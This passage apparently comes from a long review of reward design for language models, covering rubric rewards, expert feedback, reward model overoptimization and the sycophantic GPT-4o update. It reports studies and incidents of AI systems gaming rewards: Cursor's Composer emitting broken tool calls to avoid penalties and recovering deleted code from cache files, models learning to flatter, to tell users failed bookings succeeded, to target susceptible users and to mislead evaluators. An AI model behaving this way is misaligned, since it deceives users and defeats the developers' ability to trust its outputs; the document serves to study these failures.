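GRPO, a common training algorithm, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives A about +1.3, B −0.3 and C −1.1, so training makes A more likely and C less likely. But C's reward is only 0.10 below A's, even though C never mentions an ambulance. A blank answer would get a reward of 0.31 just for not inventing a dose.

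Partial credit helps because GRPO learns nothing when all the answers in a group get the same reward. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) calculate that if a model passes a pass-or-fail test 10 per cent of the time, 43 per cent of groups of eight answers give no signal. They had experts grade about 100 rewritten search queries and explain their verdicts, then turned the explanations into a four-criterion rubric for an LLM judge. The rubric, combined with an automatic measure of the search results, produced differing rewards in 44 per cent of groups, compared with 6.5 per cent for a pass-or-fail reward.

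The researchers work for the investment company Vanguard and designed the method for fields such as finance. But they tested it on about 88,000 general-knowledge questions, so the results provide little evidence about whether 100 judgements can capture financial expertise.

Language models rather than experts wrote most of the rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards*. GPT-4o wrote the medical ones from reference answers, and GPT-4o-mini used them to judge the answers of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, during training. On HealthBench, the physician-written medical test described earlier, the best rubric method scored up to 31 per cent higher than training on the judge's overall rating from 1 to 10. GPT-4o-mini also graded the test, so some of the gain may come from learning to produce answers that this judge rates highly, although the rival method was trained with the same judge.

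Gunjal and colleagues also compared rubrics from different sources by training on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and testing on 1,000 others.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall rating, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| LLM-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| LLM-written rubrics, based on reference answers | 35.9% |

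Physicians' rubrics did no better than rubrics that an LLM wrote from reference answers, and a difference of 1.1 points could easily be due to chance. Much of the expertise seems to have come from the reference answers, since rubrics written without them did worse.

It is also unclear how best to combine the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) found that a weighted sum of the criteria worked better for a newer medical model. After 200 training steps, the model scored 56.2 on HealthBench's hard subset with the weighted sum and 50.5 with the overall rating.

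### What physicians add to a rubric

In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested physicians' contribution on a larger scale. They collected 7,034 medical questions, each with two AI answers, and had three physicians choose the better one. GPT-5.1 drafted a rubric from the majority's choice, a physician suggested corrections, and another physician checked the result. Researchers and physicians then condensed recurring patterns into 119 general principles, such as how to advise a patient when a serious cause can't be ruled out. GPT-5.1 used these principles to write rubrics for 16,872 more questions without further help from physicians.

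The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, a small model. The last column comes from a separate medical test.

| Training rubrics | HealthBench, hard subset | HealthBench, all | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric training | 5.2 | 40.6 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 85.3 |
| Drafts revised by physicians | 22.9 | 51.0 | 81.7 |
| Rubrics from principles, same questions | 24.4 | 51.1 | 80.7 |
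| Rubrics from principles, with more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 87.2 |

Physicians' revisions to the draft rubrics added 4.1 points to the overall HealthBench score but only 1.7 on the hard subset, and the safety and ethics score fell by 3.6. The drafts already contained some expert judgement, because GPT-5.1 was told which answer the physicians preferred. Adding questions raised all three scores, so covering more questions may help more than carefully revising each rubric.

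The physicians' work took 632 hours and cost about $15,000, or 5.4 minutes and just over $2 per question. If that time covers all three votes, the corrections and the final check, each step took about a minute on average, and more careful revision might have helped more.

### Learning from experts' edits

Experts can show what is wrong with a text by editing it, without first writing down a general rule. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) used a 2024 collection of 1,282 AI-written paragraphs of fiction and non-fiction that professional writers had edited. Each paragraph had a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing.

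They used 1,000 of these edits to train models that predict writing quality. Each edit supplied two comparisons, one for each order of the paragraphs, and two scored paragraphs, making 4,000 training examples in total. This adds no new expert opinions, but the resulting models can rate any number of new paragraphs.

The best-performing quality model chose the text that the judges preferred 74 per cent of the time, on a test with 4,729 judgements, most of them by experts. General-purpose language models were barely more accurate than guessing, and did especially badly when one text was human-written and the other AI-written. In one example, a language model chose an AI-written paragraph over one by the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux.

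Chakrabarty and colleagues then had a language model produce several edited versions of a draft and used the quality model to choose between them. Nine experienced writers agreed with its choices 66 per cent of the time, and 72 per cent when the predicted scores differed by more than a point. The model is useful for sorting drafts, but it would still often reward the version that experts liked less.

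Like training on users' edits, this method assumes that the edited version is better. The model may also learn to spot phrases typical of AI rather than to recognize good writing.

### When expert and lay readers prefer different texts

Readers with different training can prefer different texts, so a developer's choice of judges affects the style a model learns. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), expert and lay readers compared imitations of the same authors by trained writers and by AI. The AI either worked from a prompt or was fine-tuned on the author's books. The table shows how often readers chose the human text. Some of its figures are calculated from differences the study reports.

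| Question | Readers | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is better written? | Expert | 82.7% | 37.8% |
| Which is better written? | Lay | 44.0% | 31.1% |
| Which is closer to the author's style? | Expert | 72.0% | 18.9% |
| Which is closer to the author's style? | Lay | 52.7% | 20.0% |

With prompted AI, a developer who collected votes from lay readers would have pushed the model toward writing that experts usually rejected. Fine-tuning nearly removed this difference between expert and lay preferences, possibly because it removed clichés and ornate phrases that experts noticed and lay readers didn't mind.

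*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) found that, after fine-tuning, general readers and readers with a master's degree in creative writing both preferred the AI's writing, but general readers still did so by a significantly wider margin. Both studies concern literary imitation, so they don't show whether experts and general readers differ as much over emails or reports.

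### From audit findings to tests

An expert who finds a fault can help prevent it from returning. Suppose the retailer's senior colleague discovers that the assistant promises refunds on opened software, which the returns policy forbids. The developer can write 40 emails that might trigger the mistake, add correct replies to 20 of them for training, and keep the other 20 to check every new version for the same fault, which is called a regression test. The test also needs emails from customers who are entitled to a refund, because otherwise an assistant that refused everyone would pass.

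Each email needs several runs because a single run, like a small audit, can miss a rare failure. An assistant that still makes the mistake in 10 per cent of replies would pass a single run 90 per cent of the time, but would pass all of 20 independent runs only 12 per cent of the time.

Similarly, after the clinicians' review of sensitive conversations described earlier, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models.

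Audit findings can also guide the writing of rubrics. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes failures by AI agents in CoreCraft, a simulated company. Some agents searched for the brand "Vortex Labs", found nothing because the database listed it as "VortexLabs", and stopped. An expert could turn this into a criterion that requires the agent to try another spelling. Training with expert-written rubrics in CoreCraft improved scores on three outside tests by 4.5 to 7.4 percentage points. These gains suggest that the agents learned more than the quirks of one simulation, but don't show how much of the improvement came from criteria aimed at known failures. The researchers work for Surge AI, which sells expert-made training data.

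### Criteria that experts don't write down

A lawyer may recognise a persuasive brief without being able to list everything that makes it persuasive. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much rubrics miss. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to complete 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, and 51 lawyers either scored the results with expert-written rubrics or compared them in pairs.

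When comparing pairs, the lawyers chose the work intended to be better 66.9 per cent of the time. That work received the higher rubric score only 54.2 per cent of the time, counting ties as half, and scoring with rubrics took more than twice as long as comparing pairs. On about three quarters of the positive criteria, pairs of outputs at different quality levels received the same score.

Much of this advantage may come from length, because the better work was usually longer. When Yang and colleagues reversed which text was longer in 300 comparisons, they estimated that length was associated with about 66 per cent of the lawyers' preference above chance. Removing that share would reduce the 66.9 per cent to about 56, close to the rubrics' result. The comparison isn't exact because the rubric figure has not been corrected for length, and a longer legal analysis may be better if it covers more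 exceptions. The experts also wrote the rubrics to assess work on the tasks, not to detect the differences in quality that the researchers created.

One remedy is to infer the missing criteria from what experts do. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) learns them from the comments experts leave in a text. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) compares expert writing with a model's continuation of the same passage and searches for a rubric that scores the expert's text higher. It then trains the model on the rubric and repeats the process until it can no longer find a difference. This assumes that the expert's text is better, but in the literary study, experts preferred the fine-tuned AI's writing in about 62 per cent of comparisons.

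### Disagreement averaged away

A majority vote gives each training example a single label but discards the minority's view. In *ClinAlign*, all three physicians agreed on only 55.2 per cent of questions. For the other 3,150 or so, GPT-5.1 wrote a rubric that supported the answer two physicians preferred. The reward then treated that answer as better, just as it would have after a unanimous vote.

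A developer can avoid this by training only where experts agree. *RubricsTree* (2026) uses a part of HealthBench limited to criteria that physicians strongly agreed on, such as when to refer someone to emergency care. This makes the reward more reliable but leaves out contested questions, such as whether to challenge a patient's delusion immediately. A developer can also use the proportion of votes as the label, so that a two-to-one decision has less influence than a unanimous one. This label shows how divided the physicians were but not why they disagreed.

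### Mentioning a criterion without meeting it

An LLM judge may credit an answer for mentioning the right subject, even if the answer doesn't meet the criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this by training models on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong judge. A panel of three stronger models checked the judge's decisions but did not influence training.

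The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used. At regular intervals in the medical training, the researchers looked at criteria for which the model had newly gained credit. All three panel members rejected 39 per cent of these gains at first and 65 per cent later. With the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

Both judges made similar mistakes. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, assumed the answer said something it didn't, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. For example, if a criterion required an answer to name a drug and warn about its side effects, a judge might give full credit for the name alone.

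A better judge can't fix a rubric that leaves out important faults. With the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained medical model's answers on 85.8 per cent of questions when it used the rubric. But when it judged overall quality without a rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent. On a seven-point scale, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

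Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because 90.2 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something. Only 8.6 per cent went to checking whether claims were true or penalising unwanted content. An answer could therefore gain points by adding claims and disclaimers, even if some of the claims were wrong.

An automated system generated these rubrics, so the result may be less severe with expert-written ones, although 76.1 per cent of HealthBench's weight also goes to criteria that reward a response for including something. The panel's judges were also language models and may have had their own biases, but the panel's verdicts matched those of human experts about as well as experts match one another.

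Before using a criterion, Surge AI's experts grade an answer themselves and check that the LLM judge agrees. They then edit the answer so that the correct verdict changes and check that the judge's verdict changes too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge counted "his heart" as a violation until the expert defined alliteration more precisely.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses automatic checks where possible and shows the judge only the evidence needed for each criterion. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to find and repair weaknesses in a rubric before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) ignores randomly selected criteria at each training step, so that the model can't rely on one template that satisfies them all. But dropping criteria can't add a penalty for false claims if the full rubric lacks one.

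Adding more penalties may not be enough. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfalls from LLM-written rubrics, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2 per cent. They suggest that useful pitfalls are hard to generate automatically because the writer has to anticipate a model's most serious mistakes. Audit findings could help because they record mistakes that models have made.

### What a test can show after training on it

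Training a model on a test's questions can raise its score on them without improving its answers to other questions. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on answers to 3,000 HealthBench questions, which GPT-5.1 had written while able to see the rubrics. The model's score on those questions rose from 41.3 to about 52 per cent, but its score on 2,000 other HealthBench questions showed no lasting improvement.

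Researchers usually keep some questions out of training. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains on 4,000 randomly chosen HealthBench conversations and tests on the other 1,000. The held-out set can show whether a model has only memorised answers, but both sets reflect the same physicians' habits and priorities. *MetaRubric* (2026) keeps the hard subset for testing, which also checks whether the model can handle more difficult cases.

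*Health-SCORE* (2026) also separates the criteria, training on its own rubrics and testing on physicians' rubrics. Surge AI kept its public test of 75 tasks separate from 1,000 training tasks and used tests from other researchers. Training on the 1,000 tasks raised a small model's scores on two of those outside tests by 8.4 and 10.1 percentage points. These gains are stronger evidence of general improvement than a higher score on Surge AI's own test.

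Regression tests can lose their independence even if the developer never trains on the exact test cases. If the retailer's 20 training emails and 20 test emails all mention opened software in similar words, the assistant may pass by recognising the wording, but might still promise a refund to a customer who writes that she "tried the program once". To check for this, the senior colleague could write new test emails for each release without looking at the old ones.

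## What does a model learn when it is rewarded for approval?

A model rewarded for approval learns to produce whatever people approve of, including better answers but also anything else that pleases them. As training raises approval, a small gap between approval and quality can grow.

Suppose the clerks' approval of a draft equals its quality plus its charm, and charm is unrelated to quality. If both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, then on average

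rise in quality = rise in approval × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of charm),

with both rises measured from the average draft. If quality has a variance of 4 and charm a variance of 1, a draft that scores one point above average for approval is 0.8 points better in quality. A draft that scores five points above average is 4 points better. The gap has grown from 0.2 points to 1, but choosing drafts with higher approval still gives better drafts.

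Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use this formula to describe the simplest form of Goodhart's law. In their experiments quality eventually fell, which the formula can't explain. One possible reason is that approval and quality go together in ordinary outputs but not in unusual ones. For example, a friendly draft may also be careful, but the most pleasing draft might promise every customer a refund.

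### When quality turns down

Gao and colleagues studied reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimized a language model's answers for a proxy model's score and checked the answers with the gold model.

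They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite. With both methods, the proxy's score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. For best-of-*n* sampling, the gold score followed

gold score = *d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the original model would usually write. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the score peaks at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5 and is back to zero when *d* is 5. The researchers chose this formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

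Larger proxies and more data gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than guessing.

The language models were from the GPT-3 series, so the exact curves are dated, but the pattern has appeared in later work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse. Similarly, in the 2026 rubric experiments described earlier, the trained model scored higher on the rubric, but judges rated its answers worse overall.

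Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added an estimate of how much the amount of preference data matters. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Their theory says that the best achievable improvement is roughly proportional to

√(min{log *M*, *K*}),

where *M* is the number of comparisons in the training data and *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once *K* exceeds about log *M*, the data is the limit, and further optimization risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, so it raises the achievable improvement by only about 41 per cent.

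In tests with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a curve based on √(log *M*) explained about 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in the best gold score. For the smallest proxy, log *M* without the square root fitted about as well. The researchers selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a model on the proxy's score, so the result still needs testing in full training.

In both studies the gold model is right by definition, whereas real users make mistakes. When a model is trained on their approval, more data can narrow the gap between the reward and what users think, but not the gap between what users think and actual quality.

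### Exploits in coding tools

The first gap can come from a mistake in how the developer calculates the reward. Jackson and colleagues describe two such mistakes in the live training of Cursor's coding agent, Composer.

Composer has to call tools to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained a broken tool call. Composer then began to emit broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those calls never earned a negative reward. If a success earns 1 and a failure −1, a real attempt at a task with a 20 per cent chance of success earns −0.6 on average, so training makes such attempts less likely. Nothing discouraged broken calls, so their share grew as real attempts became rarer. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

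The second mistake was in a part of the reward based on Composer's code edits. Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged it from asking too often. The share of responses containing edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

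GitHub had a similar problem with its code completion model. An early version trained by reinforcement learning favoured longer completions and added too many comments, which are notes to programmers that don't affect what the code does. GitHub began penalising unnecessary comments. GitHub doesn't explain which part of the reward favoured length, though counting retained characters would have.

None of these cases shows that users liked the bad behaviour. A programmer who received a broken tool call may well have been annoyed, but Cursor had thrown away the example.

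### Hearts and farewells at Meta

Meta's experiment with heart reactions shows more directly what happens when a developer rewards approval. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million chatbot replies to predict which replies would receive a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average scores correlated strongly (0.95) with the changes in the rate of heart reactions that Meta had seen in A/B tests.

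The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, but the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts in an A/B test.

| Measure | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | | −4% | −16% |
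| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent increase meant about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.7 to 18.7 per cent.

Users often end a conversation with a heart, so replies in the training data containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model trained with the most weight on hearts learned to say goodbye unnecessarily. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

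But the extra farewells explain little of the gain. If a "bye" still doubled the chance of a heart, they would have raised the rate of hearts by only about 2 per cent. Much of the rest probably came from a more cheerful tone, since replies became warmer but hardly changed in length. The largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

It is harder to say whether the cheerful tone was an exploit, because people may prefer a cheerful chatbot. However, the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so it offered little protection against factual errors in cheerful answers.

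### Learning which users to mislead

Meta's results are averages over all users, but a model can also learn to treat users differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with KTO, the method for learning from single thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, using other language models to play the users and supply the ratings.

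They used four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 different openings:

- A user wants support for a harmful habit, such as drug use.
- A user asks for a booking, which fails without the user seeing the error.
- A user is unsure whether to try something harmful.
- A user asks a political question that reveals their own opinion.

At first the researchers made all the simulated users reward bad behaviour in some way. For example, users tended to give negative feedback if the assistant admitted that a booking had failed. The model started out almost entirely well behaved, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging drug use and telling users that failed bookings had succeeded.

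In a second experiment, only 2 per cent of the users with harmful habits gave positive feedback for encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and continued to give the others appropriate advice.

The reward favours targeting susceptible users even though most of the feedback is sound. Among 100 users, good advice pleases 98 and encouragement pleases the other 2, so a model that can tell the two groups apart can please all 100. In the main experiment, the susceptible users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model also targeted these users when the descriptions didn't imply this, so it could use other cues.

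Standard sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks did not detect the change. After training in which 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model's scores were no different from before. Those benchmarks contain few of the cues that trigger the behaviour.

The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it happens with real people. The researchers designed the susceptible users to reward harm, and each conversation lasted only one or two turns. Training on simulated feedback also increased harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. The effect therefore isn't limited to one small model, although all these models date from 2024.

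### A disputed test with human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used real people to test whether training a model on approval makes its errors harder to spot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward usually comes from a model of human preferences.

In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and one on people's judgements of similar arguments. In the second task, a model of the same size wrote programs. It was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people usually checked programs with a few simple tests.

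The researchers then recruited 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. The table compares their verdicts before and after the models' training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
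| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models became barely more accurate, if at all. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the Chatbot Arena reward. Evaluators had an error rate of 58.5 per cent, worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing between the two possible answers to each question.

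The evaluators spent at least as long on each output as before, so they weren't putting in less effort. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics, and its arguments were less often self-contradictory. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs could pass every test the evaluators wrote.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the training setup may explain much of this. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training code cut them off after 482. In about 86 to 88 per cent of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage. Training therefore had little chance of making the model more accurate, but it could still make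 the model's arguments more persuasive.

Chandna and colleagues reran the setting with the Chatbot Arena reward, one of the original three. They gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance and no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result may therefore also have depended on the older model or the lack of reasoning.

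They did not repeat the human evaluation, so although the new model makes fewer errors, it might still make the remaining ones more convincing. They also did not retrain the programming model, though they found that the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. A strict limit on program length may also have encouraged dense code.

In a reply published with the critique on the online forum LessWrong, Wen and colleagues say that popular training software often truncates text. They left the passage out of the reward model's input to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. The critics object that the original paper never mentioned these restrictions.

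Wen and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence about training in which neither the model nor the judge can check the answer. This happens in practice, for example when a hurried clerk approves a draft without opening the returns policy. But the results are weak evidence that RLHF usually makes models more misleading, because reward and accuracy rose together in the rerun with full passages.

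The critics, including Carroll, who also worked on the experiments with simulated users, accept that approval creates an incentive to mislead. They say the problem has already occurred in live products trained on user feedback. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of the April 2025 GPT-4o update, after which the model validated a user's claim to feel like a god and a prophet.

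Evidence from newer models is less direct. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model may treat a request to reconsider as a sign that its first answer was wrong. The researchers think RLHF is a likely cause, but they inferred this from the model's behaviour and could not examine its internal workings. They also point out that correcting a real mistake looks the same from the outside as giving in to the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) is theoretical and sets out conditions under which biases in preference data carry over into the reward and then into the model's behaviour.

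### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more opportunities to exploit its reward, but argue that it also makes cheating harder to hide. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want working code and will object if they don't get it, so each exploit effectively becomes a bug report. Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition.

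Simulations can reward cheating. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training tasks in which the company deleted a feature from a program and the model had to rebuild it. In one case, the model recovered part of the deleted code's definition from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled a file to reconstruct code written by a third party. Cursor discovered both with monitoring tools.

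But real users expose an exploit only if they notice it and the reward records their reaction. Cursor had discarded the examples with broken tool calls, so the reward did not record users' reactions to them. It was Cursor's monitoring that caught Composer's unnecessary questions.

Faults that users don't notice are a more serious problem for the argument. Suppose an accepted edit gets a reward of 1 and a rejected one gets −1. Users reject 20 per cent of sound edits because they are long or hard to follow. Other edits look neat but contain an error that users notice only 10 per cent of the time. Sound edits then get an average reward of 0.6 and faulty ones 0.8. Training therefore favours the faulty edits, even though users reject every fault they notice.

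This happens whenever users reject sound work for other reasons more often than they notice the hidden fault. Cursor's argument is therefore reasonable for crashes, broken tool calls and endless questions, which users notice quickly. The argument is weak for code that hides an error message instead of fixing the cause, because Composer usually receives feedback within an hour and the problem may appear much later. It is even weaker for flattery, which users may never recognise as a fault. An A/B test that measures the same reactions doesn't help.

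### Fixes and their limits

The most common fix is to change the reward after finding an exploit. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes extra rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for faults such as leaving to-do list items unfinished. Cursor sometimes added more during training, for example after noticing that the model had started to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments or to ignore every tool except the terminal. This approach can work well, but someone has to discover each exploit first.

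For Composer 2.5, Cursor also tried to correct mistakes where they occur. One invalid tool call among hundreds barely affects the reward for the whole task. Cursor therefore inserted a hint just before the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and recorded how the hint changed the model's probabilities. It then trained the model to behave the same way without it. This makes the correction more precise, but it still depends on recognising the mistake.

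Another option is to give approval less weight. Han and colleagues found no repetitive farewells in the version with a heart weight of 0.1, although the share of replies containing "bye" still nearly tripled. They suggest counting predicted hearts only when a reply also scores highly for helpfulness, but they have not tested this.

Developers can also penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Gao and colleagues found that this had much the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the original model, though they caution that this result may depend on their settings. Developers need a separate measure of quality to know when to stop, because the proxy's score is still rising when quality begins to fall.

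Combining several reward models can also reduce over-optimization, according to research that Aouad and colleagues cite. But if the models all learn from the same users' approval, they are likely to share those users' blind spots.

Williams and colleagues used an LLM judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but in the booking scenario it also led to subtler manipulation. The model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and began discouraging users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge was less likely to flag this, and users would find it harder to detect than a missing reservation.

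Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data also had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75 per cent of the data. But it improved the model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks, so a developer who checked only those scores could have concluded that the problem was solved.

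## Why did OpenAI release a sycophantic GPT-4o over its testers' doubts?

OpenAI released the April 2025 update to GPT-4o because offline evaluations looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it. The only evidence against release was some expert testers' impression that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

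### From rollout to rollback

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model, and about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI, the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as they expected. Late that night they changed its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) to reduce the problem. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

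The fullest outside account is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Users complained of exaggerated praise for their intelligence. ChatGPT even told one of them, who had proposed a café serving soggy cereal as a joke, that the plan had potential. OpenAI acknowledged more serious effects than flattery, saying the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

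### What OpenAI knew before the release

OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the update and ran A/B tests on a handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. Four employees told the Times that users preferred the answers of one version, later called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

| Evidence | Result before release | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good, including those of behaviour | Not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy |
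| A/B test | Users seemed to like the model | Flattery can raise approval and return visits |
| Expert testers | Some were concerned about tone and style, and some felt the behaviour was slightly off | An impression, with no measurement behind it |
| Sycophancy test | None in the release process | |

The A/B test was also a poor check on this update because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had used to train the model.

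OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Press accounts often go further and say the testers warned OpenAI about sycophancy. The Decoder, for example, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone "warned against the release" because it found HH too sycophantic.

In the Times investigation, a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for tone, said the team had found that HH felt off. The article describes HH as too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

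These accounts are consistent if staff discussed sycophancy informally but never recorded it as a test result. OpenAI says it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The distinction matters because a complaint that the model flatters people suggests an obvious test, such as asking the old and new models to assess the same bad business plan, while a complaint that its tone has changed could just as easily describe a harmless difference in style.

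### How the reward may have tipped

The update combined several changes, including more recent data and new ways to use feedback and memory (information that ChatGPT keeps from earlier conversations). Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

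Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and the model writes two answers. The candid one scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs. The flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs carry a share *w* of the total weight, the rewards are

candid answer = 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*

flattering answer = 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*.

The two are equal when *w* is one third. With any more weight on thumbs, training makes flattery more likely.

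The same example shows how two changes that each look safe can cause trouble together. With a weight of 0.3 on thumbs, the candid answer still wins by 0.71 to 0.69. Now suppose memory lets the model tailor its praise to the user, which raises the flattering answer's thumbs score from 0.9 to 1.0. The flattering answer then wins by 0.72 to 0.71, although the higher thumbs score would make no difference to training without the thumbs reward.

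OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It said memory could worsen sycophancy in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. The Times reported more definitely that OpenAI's teams had identified the cause as too much weight on exchanges that users liked. But OpenAI's post-mortem doesn't describe retraining the model without the thumbs reward, which would have tested the explanation directly.

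It is also unclear how new this use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was. Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using them this way for the first time, after collecting them for years. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published just after the rollback, describes the ratings as part of how the company normally shapes its models. OpenAI may have added a separate reward signal based on the ratings, or given more weight to a kind of data it already used.

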